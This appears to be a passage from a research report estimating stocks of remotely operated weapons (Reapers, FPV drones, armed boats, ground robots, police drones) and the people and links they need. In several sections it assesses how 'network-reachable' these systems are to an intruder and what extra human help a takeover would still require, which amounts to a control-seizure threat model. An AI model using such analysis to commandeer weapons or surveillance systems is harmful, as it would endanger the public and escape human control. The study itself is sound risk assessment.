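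The Air Force still went ahead with retiring Reapers. It planned to phase out the oldest version by 2024, then the most heavily used of the newer ones through 2027, and to keep 140 until 2035, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By May 2026, combat losses had reduced the fleet to slightly below 140. Air Force leaders had once considered a fleet of about that size adequate, but the war brought it there years early, while demand was heavy.

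Sources differ by up to five years on when production ended. Task & Purpose gives 2020, Air & Space Forces Magazine 2024 and The Washington Times 2025. The 2020 date probably refers to the Air Force's decision to stop buying, because General Atomics kept delivering aircraft already on order. Restarting the line would take two to three years, according to a Congressional Research Service report described in *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest* (Stassis, 2026).

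Very few replacements are available. General Atomics told Trevithick and Altman in June that it could supply fewer than ten new Reapers, counting those it could assemble from spare parts and company-owned aircraft that had already flown. The Air Force has received money to begin buying some of them. It says there are no Reapers at the military's aircraft storage site in Arizona, although Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested that older ones could return from there. Some retired Reapers are elsewhere, and an unknown number might fly again.

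Price makes the losses harder to replace. The Air Force puts the cost of a Reaper at $30 million to $50 million, depending on its sensors and weapons. Other estimates are much lower:

- General Atomics and a 2020 Air Force announcement both give about $16 million.
- Air Force accident reports value individual aircraft at $13 million to $26 million.
- A Congressional Research Service estimate is $28 million.

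The lower prices seem to be for an older aircraft with basic equipment, while a full set of sensors can bring the cost to $50 million. Replacing the 45 Reapers lost by August would cost $1.35 billion at $30 million each, or $2.25 billion at $50 million each.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants the Air Force to field at least 45 more drones by the start of fiscal year 2029, Defense Daily reports. All of them might have to be MQ-9Bs, which are still in production and cost roughly $30 million each. Even with no losses after May, they would bring the May fleet to only 180, below the 189 minimum. The Air Force would prefer a cheaper drone that it is willing to lose, and its original target was to have 20 ready for missions in fiscal year 2031.

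## How much do small attack drones, loitering munitions and robots add?

Ukraine and Russia together probably hold about 1.3 million FPV drones at any one time, though the true number could easily be half or double that. This is several hundred for every large armed drone in the world. FPV drones greatly increase the number of remotely operable weapons but add much less to the number an outsider could command, because pilots usually steer them by short-range radio or cable. Armed boats and ground robots are far scarcer, though they now do some jobs that used to need a crew or a squad.

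### Drone production in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine will make about 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. In July, President Volodymyr Zelensky gave a total of 10 million a year for all types and set a target of 20 million, Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reports in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. Firsov's estimate fits well with that total, since it leaves out bomber drones, fixed-wing drones and interceptors. At the end of 2023, the plan was for one million.

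Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before, according to Ukraine's General Staff. Ukrainian intelligence puts the plan at 7.3 million. These are an enemy's estimates of Russia's plans, so they are weaker evidence than Ukraine's figures for its own drones. But the scale is plausible, since *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, also finds that Russia and Ukraine each make millions of uncrewed systems a year, most of them FPV drones.

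Ukraine's defense ministry reported that drone deliveries to its procurement agency in 2026 were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025. The headline of *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) is wrong because this is an increase of about 270 percent, and because it covers only one buyer's deliveries, while Ukrainian units also get drones through other channels. The agency's contracts grew faster, to 5.5 times the 2025 level, so many of the drones it has ordered do not exist yet.

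Long-range one-way attack drones are much rarer than FPV drones. Ukraine was making about 300 a day in August and wanted to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). At 300 a day, Ukraine makes about 110,000 a year, or about one for every 80 FPV drones. Russia launched roughly 4,000 to 6,000 long-range drones a month in the second half of 2025, by the Ukrainian air force's count, some of them decoys without a warhead.

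Purpose-built loitering munitions, such as the Russian Lancet and the American Switchblade, typically cost tens of thousands of dollars each, while a basic FPV drone costs a few hundred. There is no public figure for how many loitering munitions exist worldwide, but there are probably far fewer of them than FPV drones, which have taken over much of the same work in Ukraine.

### Turning yearly output into a stock

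An FPV drone normally destroys itself in its first attack, so a year's production should not be counted as a standing force. If supply and use are steady, the number on hand equals the rate of supply multiplied by the average time an army holds each drone. Similarly, if 60 customers enter a shop every hour and each stays ten minutes, about ten are inside at any moment.

Suppose an army receives 3 million drones a year and holds each for one month before using or losing it. Its stock is 3 million × 1/12, or 250,000. If it holds each drone for three months, the stock is 750,000, with no change in production.

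| | Supply per year | Stock if held two weeks | Stock if held one month | Stock if held two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian FPV drones | 8.5 million | 350,000 | 710,000 | 1.4 million |
| Russian FPV drones | 7.3 million | 300,000 | 610,000 | 1.2 million |
| Ukrainian long-range attack drones | 110,000 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 18,000 |

The holding time is the weakest part of this estimate. Neither army publishes how long its drones wait in depots, trucks and dugouts, but there are some clues.

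Ukraine would have to use or lose about 23,000 FPV drones a day to keep its stock from growing, or about 19 for each kilometre of a roughly 1,200-kilometre front. This seems high but believable given how the fighting has changed. Firsov says Russian assault groups have shrunk from 30–50 men to 2–4, because reconnaissance drones watch the ground constantly and FPV drones can catch almost anyone. Pilots have reason to use a drone on a single soldier, and many drones miss.

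Russia's plans also suggest that it expects to use each drone once. According to Ukrainian intelligence, it intended to make 7.8 million warheads for drones of all types, barely more than the number of FPV drones alone. The warhead total doesn't show how soon the drones will be used. But quick use seems likely, because both sides keep changing the frequencies they jam, and a radio-controlled drone left in storage for months may need a new radio before it can fly.

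One month is therefore a reasonable guess for an army fighting at this intensity, but not for one that uses drones much more slowly than it receives them. If Ukraine fired only half of the drones it made, its stock would grow by about 350,000 a month. If its factories kept running at the present rate after a ceasefire, they would add 700,000 a month, and within a year Ukraine could have more than 8 million FPV drones, although their batteries and radios would age.

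The number of pilots limits how many drones can fly at once. Steckler finds that every uncrewed system in the war still needs at least one human pilot, and often a crew. Many drones also fail to reach their targets. A 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which Steckler cites, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share that did from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though the strikes were still not very precise. At those rates, 70,000 to 140,000 of 700,000 drones would reach their targets without the technology, and around half a million would with it. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300, so better navigation could matter as much as further growth in production.

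### American, Chinese, Iranian and Israeli stocks

Much less is known about other countries. None of these four governments publishes an inventory of its small attack drones, and most of them use up drones far more slowly than Ukraine does. A peacetime army may keep a drone for years, so its stock can include several years of purchases. An army that bought 30,000 a year and kept each for three years would have 90,000.

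The United States probably has tens of thousands of small attack drones at most. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the country planned to buy tens of thousands in 2026 and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems. Money alone won't quickly produce a stock as large as Ukraine's. Steckler warns that mass production would require replacing Chinese components, and that the substitutes don't yet exist.

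That dependence suggests China could build more small drones than anyone else, since its factories already supply much of the world's drone parts. The number it has built for its own forces is unknown. Unconfirmed reports in late 2024 described an order for nearly a million small attack drones, for delivery by 2026. If that order was real and China has kept the drones, its stock could be larger than Ukraine's.

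Iran designed the Shahed one-way attack drone, which Russia copied, and launched about 1,000 drones at Israel in June 2025. It has since fought another war under heavy air attack, so older estimates of its drone stock are of little use. Israel has built and exported loitering munitions for decades, including the Harpy and Harop, which attack radars, but it does not disclose how many its own forces hold.

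American ground robots are few and expensive. The Pentagon committed more than $115 million to them in fiscal year 2026, according to *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*, an article in the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media that relays reporting by Defense One. The Marine Corps and the Army's Rangers are spending nearly $25 million of it on little more than a dozen vehicles for supply and counter-drone work, or up to about $2 million each. The most heavily armed is an uncrewed Marine Corps truck with a launcher that carries two anti-ship missiles with a range of more than 185 kilometres.

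### The 25,000 systems sent to Central Command

On 4 November 2026, the Pentagon announced a "massive surge" of equipment for Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reproduces the statement, and the Express Tribune's *Pentagon delivers 'massive surge' of drones, counter-drone tech to US forces* (2026) also leads with drones. The total includes counter-drone (C-UAS) systems, but a quick reader could easily mistake it for 25,000 robotic weapons, about ten times as many as all the large armed drones in the world.

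More than 24,000 of the items, about 94 percent of the total, were counter-drone systems. The rest were just over 1,300 one-way attack drones and just over 100 uncrewed vessels. "Counter-drone system" can mean a radar, a jammer, a gun or a small interceptor drone, and the Pentagon did not give a breakdown. Some of the interceptors may be remotely operable, but they are designed to hit other drones. The vessels include surface and underwater craft for reconnaissance as well as attack, so some may be unarmed.

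That leaves about 1,300 machines that clearly belong in a count of uncrewed weapons, though each can be used only once. They have a much longer range than a Reaper's Hellfire missiles, but the whole year's delivery provides only slightly more shots than the 1,080 that the Air Force's Reapers could carry in May, and a Reaper can reload. Central Command's forces may also have fired some of the drones already, so the delivery figure doesn't show how many are left.

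The announcement isn't false, and the counter-drone equipment may matter more to American troops than the attack drones do. The equipment would also give soldiers more ways to bring down their own state's drones if someone tried to turn them against it.

### Armed boats

Armed boats have probably achieved more for their numbers than any other uncrewed weapon in the war. Ukraine, which had almost no large warships left after the invasion, packed small speedboats with explosives and steered them by satellite link. The boats sank a Russian missile corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship in February and March 2024. The threat from boats and missiles led Russia to move much of its Black Sea Fleet from Crimea to ports farther east.

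Ukraine has also put missiles on the boats. In May 2025, Magura-7 boats used Sidewinders, American missiles designed to be fired from fighter jets, to shoot down two Russian Su-30 fighters over the Black Sea. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this the first recorded downing of jets by sea drones. That November, Ukrainian boats hit two tankers on their way to load Russian oil.

Ukraine doesn't publish how many armed uncrewed boats it has. Even a few hundred would barely change a worldwide count of weapons, but a few dozen have been enough to restrict a major navy. Their operators control them by satellite over hundreds of kilometres, so they are also more likely than FPV drones to be network-reachable. They are much better at denying the sea to others than at controlling it, because they can sink a freighter or scare it back to port but can't put anyone aboard to inspect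 the cargo or arrest the crew.

### Ground robots as supply vehicles

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) attributes the growth to Russian FPV drones, which have made it nearly impossible for ordinary vehicles to approach the front. Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion of ground robots. The number of units using them rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026, according to UNITED24 Media.

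Some of the increase may reflect better recording, because units earn points to spend on equipment for each successful mission they log. But other evidence also points to rapid growth. *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* puts supply and evacuation missions at more than 66,000 in the first half of the year. The total had reached 112,000 by early September, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026*.

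Very few of these missions involve shooting. *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (Farr, 2026) reports that about 19 in 20 tasks are supply or evacuation in the units that use robots most, based on Ukrainian defence ministry data and *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). A Ukrainian officer gave a much lower share, 47 percent, in a briefing reported by Small Wars Journal (2025). The figures may differ because they cover different years or units, or because one counts engineering work, such as laying mines, separately. If one in 20 missions in October was combat, there would have been about 1,600 combat missions that month, or about 50 a day along the whole front.

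Estimates of orders differ too. *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the defence ministry had contracted 25,000 robots for the first half of 2026 and that Zelensky announced plans to make 50,000 in the year. Defense One later reported just over 22,000 orders in the first seven months, or about 3,100 a month. The 25,000 was probably a target that the ministry did not quite reach on time.

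These figures give a rough idea of how long a robot lasts. A soldier told the Lowy Institute that one Termit, a tracked robot that can carry 300 kilograms, made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move. If every robot made that many trips, about 1,750 could have completed all of October's missions. With 3,100 new ones arriving each month, the average working life would be 17 days. At six trips a month each, the active fleet would be about 5,200 and the average life about 50 days. The calculation ignores robots in storage or repair and treats orders as deliveries, but it gives a holding time close to the one month assumed for FPV drones.

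Russia is also losing many ground robots, though nobody seems to have a reliable count. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) notes that the General Staff's separate tally was only 3,213 since 2022. A hit does not always destroy a robot, and different units may claim the same one, so the lower figure is safer as a count of losses.

### Positions taken and held without infantry

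In late 2025, Ukraine's Third Army Corps said that a single robot with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days. No soldiers were at the position, but crews serviced and reloaded the robot every 48 hours, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. Defense One reported that a robot with a heavy machine gun defended an important road junction against repeated attacks that year. The two accounts may describe the same mission.

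Robots have also captured territory. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a case from spring 2026, but finds that ground robots still face serious problems as infantry. It rates them much more highly for supply, evacuation and mine clearing, where they are cheaper and harder to spot than crewed vehicles.

A much larger test came near the town of Lyman in November 2026. Russian social media channels reported that the Third Army Corps had attacked with 28 armed robots. According to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, the force consisted of:

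- 18 robots carrying two anti-tank launchers each
- eight carrying explosives to detonate at Russian positions
- two with automatic grenade launchers

Ukraine attacked Russian lines with 28 armed robots and no soldiers, and Russian drones defeated the attack, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026). Axe thinks the defeat won't matter much, because Ukraine is building tens of thousands more robots and the next 28 might get through. Losing the robots may indeed matter little, since Ukraine orders 28 about every six or seven hours. But robots that got through would still have to take the position, and the 18 anti-tank robots had only 36 shots between them before somebody would have had to reload them.

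The best evidence that machines can help win a sizeable area comes from Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive in the same region. The Third Army Corps said in October that the operation had regained 277 square kilometres and 16 settlements. One of its battalion commanders estimated that robots handled about 80 percent of the corps' front-line supply, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). Reuters could not independently verify the Ukrainian accounts, although outside analysts recorded changes in territory. The corps also has infantry, so the gains can't all be credited to machines. Christopher Tuck of King's College London called the operation a local success that did not decisively change the war.

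Vivaldi is also an exception to the general rule that outsiders can't reach small systems. Reuters reported that Starshield, a satellite network that SpaceX runs for governments, carried the control links for many of the operation's strike drones and other uncrewed systems. Such a satellite link could make even a cheap drone network-reachable.

### What ground robots still cannot do

Robots have trouble surviving in the open. A Ukrainian soldier told Small Wars Journal that FPV drones were the "number-one threat" to robots, and units avoid moving them in daylight. Jamming and delays in the video link can also stop an operator from steering. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* reports that a robot drove itself nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission in November 2026. Self-driving would help when the link is lost and reduce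 the operator's workload, but it would not protect a slow vehicle from an explosive drone.

Holding ground for long is harder than the 45-day mission might suggest. A machine gun on tracks can stop people from crossing a road as long as it has ammunition, power and a working link, but it cannot dig a trench, clear its own jammed gun or treat a casualty. Each robot also takes a lot of labour to deploy. RAND points out that remote operation does not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, although the operator survives when the robot is destroyed. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, likewise finds that Ukraine is not aiming to replace soldiers. Andriy Biletskyi, the commander of the Third Army Corps, is more optimistic. He has said that units using robots well could cut their front-line infantry by up to 30 percent by the end of 2026, and eventually by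 80 percent.

Searching a building still takes people. The most common robots in Ukraine are low wheeled or tracked vehicles, which struggle with stairs, rubble and closed doors. A small drone can fly through a window and look around, but it can't open a cupboard or lift a trapdoor. Two-person teams of Ukrainian scouts still search houses on foot and clear out Russian infiltrators, sometimes hiding from drones for hours, according to EconoTimes, citing a Kyiv Independent report.

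Robots and drones can move people who cooperate. In April 2026, a robot carried a 77-year-old woman out of the fighting near Lyman after an operator sent it to her with a blanket painted with the words "Grandma, get on!", according to Livingstone. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade reported that several Russian soldiers had surrendered after an attack by ground robots and FPV drones, and that drones had then guided them to Ukrainian lines. The prisoners cooperated because they would otherwise have been attacked again. A robot can kill a person who refuses to come, but it can't handcuff him, search him for weapons or put him in a vehicle, so soldiers had to take charge of the prisoners when they arrived.

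## How much police work can be done by remote control?

Police can do much of their surveillance by remote control but can make almost no arrests that way. The world has about 20 million police officers and paramilitary troops, roughly as many as its regular armed forces have on active duty. There are probably at least tens of thousands of police drones, and nearly all of them carry cameras and no weapon. A few are armed, and some of the newer armed ones carry explosives.

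### Officers and internal security troops

*Estimating Global Law Enforcement Firearms Numbers* (Karp 2018), a Small Arms Survey paper, gives the best world total, about 19.3 million sworn officers in 2017. Sworn officers are those with the power to make arrests and carry weapons. The total includes paramilitary forces and gendarmes (police with military status), so it can be added to the 20 million soldiers without much double counting. Karp considers it an underestimate because it leaves out many smaller agencies, such as customs and prison services. If police numbers have grown in line with population since 2017, the total is now about 21 million.

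The United States had 751,989 full-time officers in 2025, according to the FBI's *Officers Killed and Assaulted in the Line of Duty, 2025* (2026). The Council on Criminal Justice's *Policing* (2021), updated in May 2026, gives about 770,000 for 2024, when the FBI's figure was about 737,000. The two counts probably differ in how they treat agencies that fail to report. The country has no national gendarmerie.

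India has far more internal security troops. Its state police forces had 2.76 million approved posts in January 2024, but 593,000 were vacant, leaving about 2.16 million officers, according to Vision IAS's *Police in States step up social media monitoring* (2026), a summary of official data. Six central armed police forces add another 953,000, according to figures from PRS Legislative Research, an Indian research institute. These central forces guard borders and important sites, and state governments often ask for them when their own police can't keep order.

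Estimates of the number of police in China range from about 2.1 to 2.9 million. StrategyPage's *Chinese International Police Training* gives 1.4 million local police and 660,000 members of the People's Armed Police, the paramilitary force that deals with riots and other emergencies. The encyclopedia entry *Ministry of Public Security (China)* puts the ministry's officers alone at more than 1.9 million, and Karp's national total is 2.9 million. The higher figures probably cover more agencies.

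### Drones that answer emergency calls

*Public Safety Drones* (Gettinger, 2018) reports that at least 910 American police, fire and emergency agencies had drones by May 2018, about 82 percent more than a year earlier. By 2024, about 1,500 police departments had them. The bigger change since 2018 has been in how police use them.

A drone-as-first-responder programme keeps drones in docks around a city, often on the roofs of public buildings. When an emergency call comes in, a pilot at a desk sends one out. The drone flies most of the way by itself and sends back live video, which the pilot can use to brief officers before they arrive. In the older method, an officer drives to the scene, takes a drone out of the car and keeps it in sight while flying it. In Sterling Heights, Michigan, drones can leave their docks in as little as 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first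 responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026).

American aviation rules normally require a pilot to keep the drone in sight, so a police department needs a waiver to fly one out of sight. The police in Chula Vista, California, were the first to get permission to send drones to emergency calls anywhere in their city (inewsource, 2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) simplified the waiver process in April 2025, and more than 1,000 public safety agencies received waivers between then and February 2026, according to *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026), published by the digital-rights group EFF. The FAA had granted only 976 in the previous seven years, so the pace rose more than eightfold, from about 140 a year to about 1,200. The FAA's *Drone Debrief* gives a similar figure of over 950 waivers in the first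 eight months of the simplified process.

Many of these agencies have not started flying, and some are fire departments. Only around 50 agencies launched such programmes between 2018 and 2024, according to Charles Werner, the founder of a public-safety drone group, quoted in *Police across the country are embracing a new first responder* (moiz8news, 2025). In the same article, the head of a company that makes the systems said that "a handful of departments per week" were adopting them. He has a commercial interest in making demand sound strong, but if he was right and a handful means about five, the country could now have about 400 programmes, compared with roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies.

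The programmes also vary in how much they fly. Police in Orlando, a city of more than 300,000 people, deployed drones more than 900 times between October 2025 and June 2026, or three or four times a day, according to Police1's *'Keep our community safe'* (2026). The justice-technology group CJTTEC points out that departments still need certified pilots. MTAS (2026), a University of Tennessee service that advises cities, finds that shortages of money, staff and training have held programmes back.

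Nobody seems to publish a total for American police drones. If 2,000 police agencies had five to ten each, there would be 10,000 to 20,000, or one for every 38 to 75 officers. Police also have perhaps 500 to 2,000 ground robots, mainly for bomb disposal, since the country has more than 400 accredited bomb squads and nearly all need at least one. The border agency has only about ten unarmed Reaper-type drones.

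### India, China, Britain and Israel

Indian state police had 1,147 drones in January 2024, up 14 percent from 1,010 a year earlier, according to Vision IAS. That is about one for every 1,900 officers. The number has probably grown much larger since. Delhi's police planned to buy 32 surveillance drones for about 3 million rupees each and eventually to have more than 100, according to Security Today's *Delhi Police to get 32 surveillance drones*. In September 2026 the Delhi government published a draft policy under which drones could reach emergency calls first, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi plans drone policy to curb pollution, boost women’s safety, create jobs* (2026).

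China publishes no regular national count of police drones. Its police probably have tens of thousands, given the size of the force and of China's drone industry, but that is a guess. British police forces have several hundred between them, and London's Metropolitan Police began a trial of first-responder drones in 2025. Israel's police do not disclose how many they have.

| | Police and internal security personnel | Police drones |
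|---|---|---|
| World | About 19.3 million in 2017, perhaps 21 million now | Unknown |
| United States | 752,000 | Perhaps 10,000–20,000 |
| India | 3.1 million | 1,147 in state forces in January 2024 |
| China | 2.1–2.9 million | Unpublished, probably tens of thousands |
| United Kingdom | About 170,000 | Several hundred |
| Israel | About 30,000 | Unpublished |

Most British police would be hard to replace with armed machines because they are unarmed themselves. According to Karp, fewer than one officer in 20 in England and Wales is allowed to carry a gun. Unarmed officers compel people mainly by taking hold of them and by relying on the public to accept their authority.

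### Armed police machines in the United States

American police have killed with a robot at least once. In July 2016, a gunman who had killed five officers in Dallas took cover inside a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, police put about half a kilogram of plastic explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot close to him and set off the charge. The improvised weapon worked because officers had already surrounded him and he stayed where he was.

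San Francisco came close to authorising the same tactic in advance. A California law, AB 481, requires police to have a public policy for military-style equipment, including drones and robots. When the city's legislators approved one in November 2022, they voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots for lethal force in extreme cases. They reversed the vote after a week of protests. The department had 17 robots at the time, none of them armed. Police in nearby Oakland had recently discussed loading a robot with live shotgun rounds, but dropped the idea. This would have needed little more than different ammunition, because the robot already carried a tube that breaks up bombs by firing water or a blank charge.

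Less-lethal weapons have met resistance too. In June 2022, days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for a drone that could stun a gunman in a school. Nine of the twelve members of its ethics board resigned, and the company paused the project. Axon now sells unarmed first-responder drones, and EFF says this is one of its fastest-growing lines of business.

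Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company, stores small drones inside schools and says its pilots can fly them at an attacker and fire pepper rounds. Florida funded a trial in 2025. The pilots work from Texas, so the drones are network-reachable, though there are very few of them and they carry only an irritant.

The law is stricter for aircraft than for ground robots. Since 2018, federal law has banned drones from carrying dangerous weapons without the FAA's permission. Several states, including Oregon and Virginia, also ban armed police drones. North Dakota's 2015 ban is narrower. Police lobbying removed less-lethal weapons from the bill, so state law still allows drones with Tasers or tear gas. These rules cover only aircraft, so they would not have applied to the Dallas robot.

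### Tear gas and explosives abroad

Israel's Border Police were dropping tear gas from drones on protesters at the Gaza fence by 2018. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used the same method against farmers marching towards Delhi. Some farmers flew kites to tangle the drones' rotors. A small drone can drop only a few canisters before it has to land for more, so a large crowd can often wait out the gas or come back when it clears.

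Some police forces have started using explosives as well. In Haiti, gangs held most of the capital, and police on foot could barely enter many neighbourhoods. Since March 2025, a government task force working with the police has used small explosive drones against the gangs. The drones have killed gang members in those neighbourhoods, but police have not regained control of most of the city. Human rights groups say the drones have killed hundreds of people, including children.

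India may soon have armed police drones on a larger scale. The Central Reserve Police Force, which has about 300,000 members, often fights insurgents and also handles riots and elections. It plans to buy one-way attack drones, which are military weapons. They are to have a range of at least 15 kilometres, half an hour's endurance and high-explosive warheads, according to Hindustan Times' *CRPF set to acquire kamikaze drones for anti-insurgency operations* (2026).

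The world's police probably have between several hundred and a few thousand armed drones and robots, most of them equipped to release tear gas. Nobody seems to have counted them properly. Explosive drones are so cheap that one large order could make this estimate too low.

### What a machine can do in four police tasks

Forcing someone to comply usually involves physical contact. American agencies reported 90,178 assaults on officers in 2025, and in 77 percent of them the attacker used only hands, fists or feet, according to the FBI. An officer can respond by grappling with the attacker and putting on handcuffs, which no police robot in regular service can do.

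| Task | Machines can do today | Machines can do in some cases | Officers still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Find and follow the suspect; give orders by loudspeaker | Identify the suspect; persuade them to surrender | Handcuff, search and transport the suspect |
| Building search | Look through windows and into open rooms; talk to people inside | Open doors, climb stairs, break glass | Check hiding places; detain people; collect evidence |
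| Crowd dispersal | Watch the crowd; broadcast warnings; drop tear gas | Drive people out of a street for a while | Remove people who sit down; make arrests; keep the street clear |
| Cordon | Watch the line; report anyone who crosses | Discourage people from crossing | Check papers; let the right people through; stop the rest |

The part of an arrest that drones do best is finding the suspect. According to NationGraph's *A Police Drone Can Reach a 911 Call in 64 Seconds*, Chula Vista's drones have responded to more than 20,000 calls and helped with 3,038 arrests, or about 15 arrests per 100 calls. Officers on the ground still made the arrests. A suspect may give up after realising that running is pointless, but an unarmed drone cannot arrest one who sits down and refuses to move. Ukraine has used machines to take prisoners under threat of death, but police in most countries could not lawfully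 threaten to kill someone merely for refusing arrest.

**Building search.** Police robots have improved on the low tracked machines common in Ukraine. Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot can climb stairs and, with an arm fitted, open many doors. In March 2024, Massachusetts State Police sent one into a house in Barnstable where a man had fired at officers. It searched two floors and found him in the basement. He knocked it over, and when it got up and started to climb the stairs, he shot it three times. Police then used tear gas and arrested him. By taking the bullets, the robot may well have saved an officer's life, but it could not have brought the man out of the house.

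**Crowd dispersal.** Police can use a drone to tell people to leave and to make it painful for them to stay. Clearing a square and keeping it clear is harder, because officers have to carry away protesters who refuse to walk and then hold the ground. Selective force is also harder to apply remotely. Officers can pull one violent person out of a crowd, while tear gas affects everyone downwind, including police.

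**Cordon.** One drone with a thermal camera can watch a stretch of fence at night that would otherwise need several officers, but people are still needed to stop anyone who tries to cross. When police blocked the gates of South Korea's parliament in December 2024, the speaker and other lawmakers climbed over the fence. A drone would have seen them, but someone would still have had to pull them down. A cordon also requires judgement about whom to let through, such as an ambulance crew or a resident going home.

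### How surveillance multiplies officers

Drones save police time by showing which calls need an officer. NationGraph reports that in a quarter of the calls that drones attended in Chula Vista, dispatchers called off patrol cars before they arrived. Los Angeles police flew 3,000 missions in a six-month trial and handled 10 percent of calls with drones alone.

Suppose a city gets 100 calls a day and sends a drone first to 40 of them. If a quarter of those 40 turn out not to need an officer, patrol cars have to attend only 90 calls, and the same officers could handle about 11 percent more calls. The real gain could be smaller, because officers also spend time on patrols, paperwork and court appearances. Some of the calls that drones cleared may also have needed little attention anyway. EFF cites an analysis of Chula Vista's drone flights that found many were for minor matters such as loud music.

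Chula Vista's drones reach the most urgent calls in an average of three and a half minutes, compared with about eight for a patrol car, according to NationGraph. Their video can show officers whether a man is holding a gun or a phone before they arrive. The police chief of nearby Oceanside told inewsource that better information for officers was the "biggest benefit" of the drones there.

The gain could be much larger for a government trying to suppress protests. Guarding ten squares with 30 officers in each takes 300 officers. If drones watch every square and crowds never gather in more than two at once, a mobile reserve of 60, a fifth as many, could be enough, provided it can travel quickly enough. Video can also let police delay using force. They can leave a large crowd alone, identify people from the recording or from their cars' licence plates, and arrest them at home one by one. EFF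 reports that the surveillance company Flock Safety has already made its drones able to read licence plates.

Police drones are also easier to reach over a network than most military ones, because first-responder programmes are designed to let pilots command aircraft from a control room. Someone who broke into such a system could watch a city from above or ground its drones. EFF describes leaked footage from San Francisco's police drones that showed people being watched for minutes without realising it. The intruder would still need officers willing to act on that information to use it against a crowd. In the example of the ten squares, crowds in five of them at once would require 150 officers, and the drones could not clear any of the squares by themselves.

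## How many people and what links does a remote weapon need?

Keeping one Reaper over an area around the clock takes roughly 170 to 210 people. An FPV drone takes only a few people, but they usually have to be within a few tens of kilometres of it. An intruder who gets into a weapon's data link would still need other people to fuel, arm and launch the weapon. Many links run only to a pilot in a nearby dugout or truck, so someone on another continent cannot send commands over them.

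### One Reaper flight

Before a patrol, planners have to find enough people to fly it, then arrange a launch site and control stations, an officer in the main Reaper wing told Air Force Reserve Command. The flight itself has six main steps:

1. Maintainers at the airfield inspect and fuel the aircraft, and weapons specialists load its missiles or bombs.
2. A maintainer starts the aircraft with a portable control station, then transfers control to a distant crew.
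3. The pilot and sensor operator, usually in the United States, supervise by satellite while the autopilot takes off.
4. The crew fly to the target area. Analysts at other bases watch the video and pass on what they find.
5. New crews take over in shifts, because a flight often lasts more than 20 hours.
6. The autopilot lands the aircraft, and the ground crew repair, refuel and rearm it.

The handover in step 2 is fairly new. Under the older method, a launch-and-recovery crew at the airfield flew the take-off and landing by direct radio, and the American crew took over in between. The 178th Wing, an Ohio Air National Guard unit, describes this arrangement in its fact sheet. Pilots used direct radio because the satellite link has a delay, according to Munguia's *SLR*, an Air Force article on satellite launch and recovery.

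Most of that delay comes from distance. The Reaper's communications satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. The picture travels up to a satellite and down to the pilot, and the pilot's command returns the same way. That round trip is at least 143,000 kilometres, which takes almost half a second at the speed of light. The equipment adds more delay, so a pilot landing the aircraft by hand would be reacting to an out-of-date picture.

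The autopilot avoids this problem because it runs on the aircraft, but an Air Force spokesperson said it "still requires a human crew to ensure safety of flight". One squadron that used to teach manual take-offs and landings entered combat in October 2025 and now flies every phase of flight by satellite, according to O'Shea's *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW*.

The new method also lets more of the flight be controlled over a network. Someone who controls only the satellite link can now launch a Reaper once maintainers have prepared and started it, which was not possible under the old method.

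### Staffing for a round-the-clock patrol

The Air Force assigns ten pilots and ten sensor operators to each patrol, according to *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. Only two of the 20 fly at a time. The others cover the remaining shifts, days off, training and paperwork.

Aircrew are a small part of the total. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists the people needed for 24 hours, which add up as follows:

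| Role | People |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| Video analysis | 30 |
| Weapons and tactics | 16 |
| Pilots | 14 |
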